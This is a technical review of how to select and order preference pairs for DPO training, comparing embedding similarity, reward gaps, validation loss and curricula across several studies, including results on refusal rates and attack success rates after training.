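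For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on test prompts. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had shifted probability to answers that complied with the request, much as training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" had raised the probability of "Yes".

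Label errors can't account for this. The results were similar when the researchers broke the ties at random, which made half of the labels on those pairs meaningless. By the 1 − 2e calculation, the pushes from those labels should have cancelled out, but the model got considerably worse. Similar pairs can therefore do damage that better annotators wouldn't prevent.

*Unintentional Unalignment* also reports that filtering helps. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, but filtering raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked as well, but refusal rates dropped again when more were kept.

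The main comparison doesn't include training on a random 5% of the pairs, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from training less. Training less can't explain all of the benefit, because it would limit the damage but wouldn't by itself make a model refuse more often. A simpler filter might also have worked. Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each, so dropping all same-type pairs would have removed many of the same examples. CHES would be more useful where no judge can sort responses into types so neatly, but the researchers haven't tested whether filtering by it improves models on general instructions. They also point out that DPO has often worked well in general training, which suggests that displacement there is usually harmless.

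Another option is to change the loss, most commonly by adding a term that directly rewards the chosen response, as in supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues object that with typical settings (β = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the new term), this term pushes up the chosen response at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, so it can dominate training. Their method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture of λ parts the current model and 1 − λ parts the reference model. Pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero then lowers the loss by only a limited amount. They prove, for a single pair and a loss that falls at every step, that the chosen response's probability stays at or above 1 − λ times its original value. With λ = 0.5, the chosen response in the earlier example couldn't fall from 0.4 to below 0.2. If such a loss works as intended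 on real data, there is less reason to discard similar pairs.

### Small revisions with a clear winner

Similar pairs can also help training, provided that one response is clearly better. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2025) create such pairs instead of searching for them, using a method called CLAIR. The model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger model improves it while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected response and the revision becomes the chosen one. In one example, the revision keeps the outline of an answer about restaurants in Paris but corrects the number of restaurants from two to three.

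They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets built from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The first used the revisions written by GPT-4-turbo. The second (own answers) used pairs of the model's own answers, judged by GPT-4-turbo. The third (other models) used existing judged answers from other models. For the fourth (fresh answers), GPT-4-turbo wrote a new answer to each prompt, which was automatically preferred to the model's own. The table gives the average change in score over 18 passes through the data on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. APO-zero, their own loss, separately pushes the chosen response's implicit reward up and the rejected one's down. Word overlap is the share of distinct tokens the two responses have in common.

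| Dataset | Word overlap | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR revisions | 43% | −1.7 | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Own answers | 39% | +0.6 | +2.7 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Other models | 18% | −0.7 | +2.9 | −2.0 | +1.3 |
| Fresh answers | 24% | −6.9 | −4.4 | −2.7 | −12.0 |

The first and last rows are the most useful to compare because GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in both. Under either loss, the model did far better when trained on GPT-4-turbo's revisions of its answers than on new answers GPT-4-turbo wrote. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues attribute this to the revisions having fewer irrelevant differences. Another possible reason is that a revision keeps much of the model's own wording, so the model has to change less to produce it.

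With plain DPO, however, the revisions had no advantage over pairs of the model's own answers, scoring 2.2 points lower on the June version and level on the August one. The paper's headline gain of 7.65 points comes from APO-zero and the best of the 18 checkpoints, and picking the best of 18 noisy scores usually overstates a method's performance. It makes sense that similar pairs would benefit from a loss like APO-zero, since it explicitly raises the likelihood of the chosen response, which works against displacement. But a developer who uses DPO can't assume the same gain.

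The results also depend on the test. On AlpacaEval 2, the best gain was 7.6 points from pairs of the model's own answers and 5.1 points from revised pairs. The two datasets have similar word overlap, at 39% and 43%, so extra similarity probably explains little of the difference in their results. The clearer improvement within each revised pair may matter more.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues didn't test similarity as a selection rule. How they made each pair determined its label, whereas under the hard rule an annotator has to decide which of two similar responses is better, if either is.

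### Distance as noise, quality as signal

*DCRM* applies the same idea to selection. For each pair, the score is

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{\Delta e + \Delta p + 1},$$

where Δr is the reward gap according to a reward model, Δe is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one response into the other, and Δp is the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. Two identical responses have no reward gap and score zero.

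Suppose the two paracetamol answers differ by one token, with a log-probability difference of 2 and a reward gap of 1. Their score is 0.23/4 = 0.058. A clear answer and a rude, irrelevant one might have a reward gap of 3, an edit distance of 300 and a log-probability difference of 49, for a score of 0.45/350 = 0.0013. The second pair has three times the reward gap but a score about 45 times lower. The numerator cannot exceed 0.5, while edit distance grows with response length, so the score tends to favour pairs of short responses.

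The researchers trained Llama and Gemma models on datasets with different average scores and compared the gains on AlpacaEval. The gains had a correlation of 0.59 with DCRM, 0.43 with the reward gap alone, −0.51 with edit distance alone, and −0.55 with log-probability difference alone. Larger distances went with smaller gains, but the datasets with the largest distances also took their responses from other models, which may be harmful for separate reasons.

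Selecting pairs from a fixed pool avoids most of that confusion. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B-Chat and used several methods to choose one pair from each set of five.

| Rule for picking the pair | AlpacaEval win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| Largest reward gap | 22.4% | 16.7% |
| Highest DCRM | 22.4% | 16.1% |
| DCRM without edit distance | 24.0% | 14.6% |
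| Smallest distance, ignoring the reward gap | 14.8% | 13.0% |

The last row is the closest test of the hard rule here, although it measures distance by edits and log-probabilities rather than embeddings. Picking the most similar pair without considering the reward gap lost more than three-quarters of the gain on AlpacaEval and nearly half of it on Arena-Hard, though the model still improved.

Taking distance into account made no difference for Llama 2. The researchers suspect that its responses to a prompt are already so alike that there is little distance to remove. It did help in some other settings. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, choosing the highest DCRM instead of the largest reward gap raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 22.8% to 24.8%. These results support using similarity to choose between pairs that have a clear winner, but give little support to using it alone.

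### When style gives the answer away

The easy rule has the opposite weakness. A model can lower its loss by learning any difference between chosen and rejected responses that recurs across many pairs, even one unrelated to quality. In *DCRM*, GPT-4o-mini named the three most prominent differences in each of 200 training pairs. Even in the best dataset, only about 45% of those differences were relevant to quality and favoured the chosen response. The rest included differences in tone and writing style. For one model, the changes in its answers after training had a similar distribution to the differences in the training pairs, so it had picked up irrelevant differences along with the useful ones.

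One comparison in the paper uses two datasets with the same responses but different labels. Each pair contains an answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from the weaker Mistral-7B. A reward model picks the winner in one dataset, choosing Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, while Gemma's answer always wins in the other. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had an AlpacaEval win rate of 14.2% before training, 20.0% after training on the reward model's labels, and 10.3% after training on the labels that always favored Gemma.

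If the reward model was right, about 30% of the labels in the fixed dataset were reversed. Each response's source also perfectly predicted its label, so the model could lower its loss by learning to sound like Gemma. For example, the chosen responses contained more emojis, and after training the model's answers did too.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on safety. They fine-tuned six base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then ran DPO on 10,000 safety prompts, using seven methods to make the preference pairs. They attacked each trained model with 100 harmful requests, and GPT-4o judged whether each attack succeeded. The table shows the attack success rates for four of the seven methods, where lower is better.

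| Model | Model's own responses | Responses from eleven models | Original human-labelled pairs | GPT-4o's response beats model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10% | 25% | 22% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16% | 30% | 27% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1% | 4% | 4% | 30% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3% | 5% | 25% | 52% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27% | 30% | 35% | 66% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 29% | 39% | 41% | 66% |

In the first two columns, a reward model picked the best and worst responses. In the last column, GPT-4o's response was always the chosen one. This produced some of the least safe models, although one might expect it to teach safe behaviour most clearly. On general benchmarks, a parallel set of models trained with general prompts scored almost the same whichever method Wang and colleagues used. Ordinary capability tests may therefore not reveal this kind of failure.

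When Wang and colleagues trained models on GPT-4o's responses, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones nearly perfectly. They infer that the models had learnt to recognise a style rather than what makes a response safe. With the model's own responses, the loss fell slowly and the classifier's scores for the two groups overlapped. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Safety was also worse when the two groups were very hard to separate, perhaps because the pairs differed too little in safety for the models to learn from.

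The researchers couldn't identify the style. In one dataset, which paired human-chosen responses with the model's own, attacks succeeded 51% of the time. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs with equal relevance scores. So developers can't rely on controlling for the obvious features to fix the problem.

The large gap between the first and last columns is convincing, but the ranking of the first two is less certain. With 100 prompts, the differences of 2 or 3 points for three of the models could be chance. Wang and colleagues also report a cruder, keyword-based measure, which gives a different order. By that measure, the eleven-model pool was the safest of the seven methods for five models and tied with the model's own responses for the sixth. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, attacks succeeded 12% of the time with the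 pool and 68% with the model's own responses. A keyword test can easily misclassify an evasive answer as harmful, so GPT-4o's judgement is probably better, but the two measures shouldn't differ by that much.

The study compares sources of responses and doesn't vary embedding similarity directly. The eleven-model pool, whose responses vary widely, did much better than always preferring GPT-4o. As with Gemma and Mistral, the worst results came when the source of a response determined its label. Dissimilar pairs are therefore riskier when the same differences separate preferred from rejected responses across the whole dataset. An easy rule should carry less of this risk when applied to one model's samples than to a pool of strong and weak models, where the least similar pair will often contain one response from a strong model and one from a weak model.

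### Judging similarity and clarity together

The two safety studies report apparently conflicting results for pairs of a model's own responses, which gave the safest models in *More is Less* but made models much less safe in *Unintentional Unalignment*. This is probably because the models in *Unintentional Unalignment* had already learnt to refuse, and most pairs contained two refusals. *More is Less* started with less thoroughly trained models and paired the best and worst of several sampled responses, so its pairs were more likely to contrast a safe response with an unsafe one. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, training on human-labelled responses from many different models caused no displacement and no loss of refusals. Mixing sources was harmful in *More is Less*, but in both studies training worked when the paired responses differed in the behaviour that the developer wanted to change.

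Embedding similarity doesn't show whether one response in a pair is clearly better than the other. Two refusals worded differently may have the same cosine similarity as two medical answers with different doses, but only the medical pair is worth training on. A developer who has only embeddings and no budget for other checks has reason to avoid the most similar pairs, because many of them will have no clear winner. Doing so also discards useful pairs like the medical one.

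A developer with a slightly larger budget could ask annotators how strongly they prefer the winner, as Meta did, and keep a similar pair only if the preference is strong. If 40% of the similar pairs pass, each usable pair takes two and a half annotations on average. A strong preference isn't enough for very different pairs, since an annotator may strongly prefer a response for its tone. For these, the developer could check the dataset as a whole by training a simple classifier to guess the chosen response without seeing the prompt, and look more closely at the pairs if the classifier is nearly always right.

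## Selecting by reward gap or training loss instead of similarity

A reward gap measures how much better one response is than the other, which embedding similarity can't measure. A model's loss on a pair shows whether the recorded label fits what the model has learnt from other pairs. Both are harder to compute than similarity, and researchers who select by them disagree about which pairs to keep. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, got better models by dropping the half of a dataset with the highest loss. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, got better models by keeping only the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, which by their formula are the pairs with the highest loss.

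### What each score needs

Computing a reward gap takes one reward model pass per response and a subtraction. The reward model can score unlabelled pairs, but doing so already labels them, because the higher score marks the preferred response. Anyone who doesn't trust the model to replace annotators also has some reason to doubt its reward gaps.

An implicit reward gap is the difference $d = \hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)$ between the implicit rewards that a language model trained with DPO gives the two responses in a pair. Computing it takes four forward passes per pair, because both the trained model and its reference model must process both responses. Without a preference label, a developer can compute the size of the gap but not its sign.

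The DPO loss on a pair depends only on $d$ and falls as $d$ rises. So for any one model, ranking pairs from lowest to highest loss gives the same order as ranking them from largest to smallest gap.

| Invented pair | Gap $d$ | Size of gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.13 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 |
| C | −1.5 | 1.5 | 1.70 |

"The smallest gap" can mean the smallest absolute gap or the smallest signed gap. B has the smallest absolute gap, because the model gives its two responses nearly equal rewards. C has the smallest signed gap, which is negative because the model gives a clearly higher reward to the response that the annotator rejected.

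A model's loss on pairs it has trained on is misleadingly low, because it may have memorised their labels. Gao and colleagues avoid this by splitting the dataset into random halves, training a model on each half, and scoring each model on the half it hasn't seen. They do this for three different splits and average each pair's three losses to get its validation loss. The six trial runs process as much data as three full passes through the dataset before the real training starts.

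| Score | What the developer needs first | Extra computation | Usable before labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | A model that produces embeddings | One pass per response | Yes |
| Reward gap | A reward model | One pass per response | Yes |
| Implicit reward gap | A DPO-trained model and its reference model | Two passes per response | Size only |
| Validation loss | A label for every pair | Six trial runs on half the data, then scoring | No |

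### Dropping the pairs with the highest loss

Gao and colleagues first checked whether difficulty is a stable property of a pair. They recorded the training step after which a model's implicit reward gap on a test pair stayed above 0.4. Four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, each run ten times, learnt 300 test pairs in much the same order. Finding that step requires an evaluation after every update, but validation loss gives nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 for each model.

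They then trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. One run used all the pairs in random order, and another used all of them from lowest to highest loss. A third used only the lowest-loss pairs (50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of the Argilla data) in random order. In the sorted runs, the win rate dropped once training reached the high-loss pairs. Before that, sorted low-loss pairs did about as well as shuffled ones, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the high-loss pairs and little from the order.

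Selective DPO keeps the 50% of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest loss and trains on them in order of increasing loss.

| Test | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, Selective DPO | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 10.4% | 17.0% | 15.9% | 24.1% |
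| GSM8K, school mathematics | 30.4% | 14.5% | 54.8% | 48.8% |

The 9–16% higher win rate claimed in the abstract is in percentage points of raw win rate. Adjusted for length, the gains are 12.0 and 6.7 points, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to favour longer responses. They also took the DPO win rates from an earlier paper, so different training settings may explain some of the gain. Their own three-way comparison doesn't have this problem, because it used a learning rate tuned for ordinary DPO. In that comparison, including the high-loss half of UltraFeedback lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall.

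Dropping high-loss pairs lowered the mathematics scores. Gao and colleagues suggest that the selection removes many mathematical prompts because they often have a high loss, and that the Mistral model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. When they kept 60% of the pairs instead of 50%, the Mistral model's score recovered to 28.6%.

They also estimated that the best share of the Argilla data to keep for Qwen-2.5 models was 64% at 3 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. They interpret this as larger models having the capacity to learn from more difficult pairs. These figures are the peaks of fitted curves for one model family on one small dataset. A large model also wouldn't necessarily learn best from difficult pairs alone, since even the largest did best without the hardest 19%.

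Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Best, Forget the REST*, change the DPO loss so that it filters out the most ambiguous pairs. They argue that these pairs can dominate the gradient when the reference model is poorly aligned with human preferences. Their method, RAPPO, takes only a few lines of code, but like any version of DPO it needs labelled pairs. On the PKU-SafeRLHF benchmark, they report that RAPPO's helpfulness score was 34.8% higher than DPO's and its harmlessness score 21.0% lower. If a higher harmlessness score is better, RAPPO made the model more helpful but less safe than DPO did.

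### Wrong labels or difficult tasks

Gao and colleagues concluded that label errors weren't the main reason high-loss pairs lowered the win rate. Using Mistral-7B and the Argilla data, they flipped the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss, which should help if most of those labels are wrong. The win rate still dropped.

But flipping every label in a group helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% are wrong, the 1 − 2e calculation gives an average push of 0.4g before flipping and −0.4g afterwards. Flipping makes things worse, even though the errors had already cancelled 60% of the signal. The test therefore rules out a majority of wrong labels, but not a large minority.

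In a second, more informative test, Gao and colleagues flipped only the labels that a reward model identified as wrong. This raised the length-adjusted win rate by 0.3 points for Mistral-7B and 0.9 for Llama-3-8B. Selective DPO raised it far more, so correctable label errors probably aren't the main problem. But flipping can't fix a pair whose responses are equally good, or an error that the reward model also makes.

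The example pairs suggest a mixture of causes. Around the 60th percentile of loss, where performance begins to fall, the paper's examples are correctly labelled but difficult, such as adding a fifteen-digit number or translating Japanese into Filipino. At the highest losses, Gao and colleagues consider two of their three examples mislabelled. One prompt asks for punctuation in a line about a ferry trip. The rejected response only adds the punctuation, while the chosen one adds a long description of the route.

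A high loss can also mean that a pair goes against the prevailing style of its dataset. In all three of the lowest-loss examples, the chosen response is plain and the rejected one is in a babyish voice, full of stage directions such as "giggle". In one of the highest-loss examples, the gushing response is the chosen one. A trial model that had learnt to avoid that voice would have a high loss on this pair whichever answer was better.

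### Keeping the smallest gaps

Qi and colleagues scored each pair with a Llama 3 model that had already been trained on preferences, kept the 10% with the smallest signed gaps, and trained a different 8-billion-parameter model on them with DPO. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Dataset | 10% with smallest gaps | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
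| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The pairs with the smallest gaps beat a random selection by about 1 point in every row. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.4 points, so no single row is convincing, but the difference is in the same direction in all four. If raw win rates are also counted, the selected 10% beat the full dataset on seven of eight scores. But on Skywork a random 10% also beat the full dataset, by 1.5 points, so some of the advantage may come from training on less data with these settings.

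The results for reward models are weaker. When Qi and colleagues trained a reward model on each dataset, the selected 10% beat the full data on only one of the four overall scores. On Skywork, accuracy on reasoning questions was 61.4%, against 83.5% with all the data. A random 10% did almost as badly, at 63.4%, so the drop came mainly from using less data.

The paper argues for small gaps because DPO gives a pair more weight when the gap is near zero than when the gap is large and positive. But DPO gives even more weight to pairs with negative gaps. The paper calls negative gaps undesirable, yet its ranking puts the most negative ones first. The gaps are also computed with the scoring model, whereas DPO starts out giving every pair the same weight for the model about to be trained.

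Qi and colleagues also varied the share of SHP that they kept when training reward models. Overall accuracy was 62.8% with 5% of the pairs, 70.6% with 10%, 71.1% with 15% and 70.1% with all of them. The poor result at 5% is more likely to be due to many bad labels among the pairs with the most negative gaps than to a lack of data, because that subset still has about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the Skywork subset that gave 75.9%. Confirming that bad labels are the cause would require a comparison with a random 5%.

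The paper's comparison with Selective DPO doesn't settle the disagreement. Qi and colleagues describe that method as choosing pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which isn't how Gao and colleagues chose them. Qi and colleagues also ran it with 10% of the data instead of 50%.

### Near zero and below zero

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested near-zero and negative gaps separately. They computed reward gaps with a separate reward model, and implicit gaps with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on 2,000 random pairs. For each rule and each of three datasets, they selected 2,000 pairs, trained another copy of the Llama model on them, and had GPT-4 judge the answers.

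| Pairs selected | TL;DR summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest positive implicit gap | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit gap near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative implicit gap | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| Largest positive reward gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward gap near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Most negative reward gap | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
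| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Deng and colleagues found that pairs with the most negative gaps did far worse than random pairs on all three datasets, whichever way they measured the gap. Pairs with gaps near zero did only slightly worse than random pairs. Yang and colleagues had found pairs with near-zero gaps generally better than random ones, so the value of these pairs remains unclear.

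A large positive gap isn't always a safe choice either. On TL;DR, the largest implicit gaps gave a win rate almost 16 points below that of random pairs, while the largest reward gaps did very well. The two kinds of gap correlate only weakly, so Deng and colleagues combine them. Their method, BeeS, converts each gap into a rough probability that the label is right, then combines the two probabilities as if they were independent evidence:

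$$p = \frac{p_1 p_2}{p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

If both scores give a pair a probability of 0.9, the combined probability is 0.99. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is 0.5. In the same test, BeeS reached 83.3%, 90.3% and 91.7% on the three datasets.

Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback selected by BeeS also beat training on the full dataset for several larger models. For Qwen-2.5, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 39.7% to 46.2% at 7 billion parameters, but only from 50.0% to 50.2% at 14 billion, where the raw win rate rose by 2.9 points. The smaller length-adjusted gain at 14 billion fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models tolerate more difficult data.

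Another result in the paper doesn't fit their explanation well. When Deng and colleagues trained a model only on the pairs with the most negative gaps, the loss fell as quickly as it did on the most positive ones. If those pairs were beyond the model's capacity, it should have learnt them slowly. They probably have a high validation loss because the trial models learnt the opposite preference from the rest of the data. Limited capacity could still explain the pairs in the middle of the ranking, such as the long addition.

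### How bad the rejected response should be

A developer who samples and scores many responses can build pairs with a chosen reward gap instead of searching for them. *Finding the Sweet Spot* does this with 200 responses per prompt. The researchers calculated each prompt's mean reward μ and standard deviation σ, then took the responses nearest to μ, μ ± σ and μ ± 2σ, along with the highest and lowest. The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rates for models trained on pairs in which the chosen response is always the highest-scoring one.

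| Rejected response | Llama-3-8B base | Llama-3-8B instruct | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 200 | 16.8% | 43.1% | 15.9% | 33.5% |
| μ − 2σ | 19.1% | 48.1% | 19.6% | 34.2% |
| μ − σ | 18.6% | 47.8% | 17.3% | 31.7% |
| μ | 17.8% | 47.7% | 17.3% | 28.9% |
| μ + σ | 17.6% | 38.1% | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| μ + 2σ | 10.6% | 25.9% | 8.0% | 19.8% |

The smallest reward gap is the worst choice for every model, but the largest isn't the best. Rejecting the response two standard deviations below the mean reward beats rejecting the worst one by 0.7 to 5.0 points. Training on the best and worst responses gave the lowest training loss of the six sets tracked, which suggests that the model overfit to a contrast that was too obvious.

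The exact position matters less than the paper implies, since anything from μ − 2σ to μ works almost equally well for the Llama instruct model. That helps explain why the paper's lower-compute rule, which rejects the lowest-scoring of five random responses, also works. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the lowest of 200 is about 2.7 below.

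The rule that needs less compute still uses the highest-scoring sample as the chosen response. With 400 samples per prompt, it gave the Llama instruct model a win rate of 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the best of 400 with the worst. But an earlier paper had reached 48.2% by pairing the best of only five samples with the worst. Most of the benefit therefore came from not using an extremely bad response as the rejected one, and the other 395 samples added about one percentage point.

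### The quality of the chosen response

A reward gap can be large because the chosen response is excellent or because the rejected one is terrible. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separate these cases in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on different pairings.

Training on pairs with the best response chosen and the worst rejected gave a length-adjusted win rate of 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2. Rejecting the second-best response instead of the worst lowered the win rate to 33.6%, while choosing the second-worst instead of the best lowered it to 25.8%. In a further test, using a better chosen response with about the same reward gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap with the same chosen response added only 0.8 to 1.4.

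Their theory offers an explanation. If chosen and rejected responses come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimises the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Suppose a response makes up 20% of the chosen responses and 5% of the rejected ones. The ratio is 4, so with β = 1 its probability rises fourfold relative to a response that is equally common in both groups. If the developer replaces some bad rejected responses with even worse ones, the ratio changes mainly for responses that are rarely chosen. Good responses keep nearly the same ratio, so the trained model may barely change.

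This seems to conflict with *Finding the Sweet Spot*, where using a response close to the best as the rejected one badly hurt performance. The results probably differ because the smallest reward gaps were different sizes. Among 200 samples from one model, the highest-scoring response and the one at μ + 2σ may be almost equally good. Pan and colleagues drew on responses from several sources, and even their small-gap pairs had an average reward difference of 1.3 to 1.5 points. The gap seems to need a minimum size, beyond which improving the chosen response helps more than worsening the rejected one.

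Picking the pair with the largest reward gap among several candidates always makes the best candidate the chosen response, so some of the benefit usually credited to the gap may come from the quality of that response alone.

### Explaining the disagreement

The validation loss used by Gao and colleagues and the signed implicit gap used by Qi and colleagues are the same quantity computed with different scoring models. The choice of scoring model probably can't reverse the ranking by itself, since Deng and colleagues found a strong correlation between the implicit gaps of 1- and 3-billion-parameter models, and Qi and colleagues got similar results with three different scoring models. Reward gaps from a separate reward model correlate weakly with implicit gaps, so the results in *Finding the Sweet Spot* and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* don't directly support either side.

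Model size doesn't explain the disagreement either, because Gao and colleagues trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and Qi and colleagues ran DPO on one with 8 billion.

Label quality could matter more. If a scoring model rates the rejected response higher in 4% of a dataset's pairs, the 10% with the smallest signed gaps will include those pairs and a larger group with gaps just above zero. If it rates the rejected response higher in 30% of pairs, the selected 10% will all be pairs of this kind. The same rule would therefore select mostly uncertain pairs from a clean dataset and probable label errors from a noisy one. However, Deng and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used UltraFeedback, and the pairs with the smallest signed gaps did very badly in one study and slightly better than random in the other.

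The share of data kept may account for some of that difference. Deng and colleagues selected 2,000 pairs, about 3% of UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues kept 10%. If the few per cent of pairs with the most negative gaps are harmful and the next few per cent are useful, both results could be right. The jump in accuracy between 5% and 10% of SHP fits this explanation, although it comes from reward models on a different dataset. A direct test would rank one dataset by implicit gap, divide it into ten equal bands, and train the same model on each.

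For now, the evidence favours dropping pairs that a trained model clearly ranks in the opposite order to their labels. Gao and colleagues report gains of 7 to 12 points after adjusting for length, and Deng and colleagues show that pairs with the most negative gaps do severe damage. Qi and colleagues report an advantage of about 1 point over random selection. The evidence for dropping every pair with a gap near zero is weaker, since those pairs did only a little worse than random ones in Deng and colleagues' experiments and better than random ones in Yang and colleagues'.

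### Applying these results to embedding similarity

Selective DPO isn't on its own evidence for the easy rule, because these experiments don't show that high-loss pairs tend to be hard by embedding similarity. Gao and colleagues compared validation loss with response length, reward-model gaps and GPT-4's rating gaps, and none of the three separated low-loss from high-loss pairs well. Since the reward gap is a poor guide to loss, there is little reason to assume that embedding similarity would be a good one.

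Deng and colleagues included a rule meant to represent pairs of similar responses. It picks pairs whose two responses have nearly equal IFD scores, which measure how closely a response is related to its prompt. On the three datasets its win rates were 41.3%, 90.0% and 83.6%, compared with 46.5%, 84.3% and 82.9% for random pairs. This result isn't a test of hard pairs, because two responses can be equally related to a prompt and still be very different from each other, as the sonnet and the limerick about autumn are.

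Even a real correlation could be too weak to be useful. If similarity and loss were roughly normally distributed with a correlation of ρ, the share of the more similar half that also fell in the higher-loss half would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

If similarity and loss are uncorrelated, the more similar half of the pairs contains 50% of the high-loss pairs. That share is 60% at a correlation of 0.3 and 75% at 0.7. At 0.3, a developer who dropped the more similar half to remove high-loss pairs would still keep 40% of them, and 40% of the dropped pairs would be low-loss.

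Selecting by similarity and selecting by loss would treat some pairs differently. The ferry example has one of the highest losses in its dataset, but it pairs a single line with a long passage, so its cosine similarity may well be low. A rule that selects easy pairs by similarity could keep it, while Selective DPO would drop it.

Similarity also doesn't measure the quality of the chosen response, which had the largest effect in Pan and colleagues' experiments. If a rule selects a pair from K candidates in a way unrelated to quality, the pair includes the best candidate with probability 2/K, which is 67% for three candidates, 40% for five and 7% for thirty. Generating more candidates therefore gives a similarity rule more pairs to choose from but makes it more likely to miss the best response. A developer with a reward model could reduce this problem by discarding the lowest-scoring candidates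 before comparing embeddings, but would have to score every candidate.

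## Training on easy pairs first and hard pairs later

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model on each subset and never tested an order, so their results don't show whether to start with the easy pairs and finish with the hard ones. The only experiment that seems to have sorted preference pairs by embedding distance is in an appendix to *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, by Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), and it also changed the loss and the learning rate. Other researchers sort by the gap between two scores, by which models wrote the responses, or by how similar two images are. Their results apply to pairs sorted by embedding distance only by analogy, and the analogy is weak wherever the similarity of two responses is a poor guide to how much they differ in quality.

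### Setting up a curriculum

A developer scores every pair for difficulty and sorts the pairs by score. Training can follow the sorted list directly, but most curricula divide it into stages and shuffle the pairs within each stage. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) describes a curriculum for image generators. A reward model ranks the images for each prompt, and training moves from pairs far apart in the ranking to pairs that differ in finer details. The method also leaves out pairs whose ranks are too close together.

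An abrupt change of data between stages can make training unstable, so the developer may mix in some pairs from the previous stage. If she adds 1,400 old pairs to 7,000 new ones, the old pairs make up a sixth of the total.

She must also decide whether to keep the original reference model. DPO gives label errors more weight as a model learns, and training on easy pairs may teach it to prefer the better response in hard pairs too. If the implicit reward difference on hard pairs is already 1.0 when training reaches them, and 35% have reversed labels, the average push is

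$$0.65 \times 0.27 - 0.35 \times 0.73 = -0.08,$$

which is away from the better responses. At the start of training, when every weight is 0.5, the same pairs would have given a push of +0.15. With a fixed reference model, saving the hard pairs for last can therefore make their label errors more harmful.

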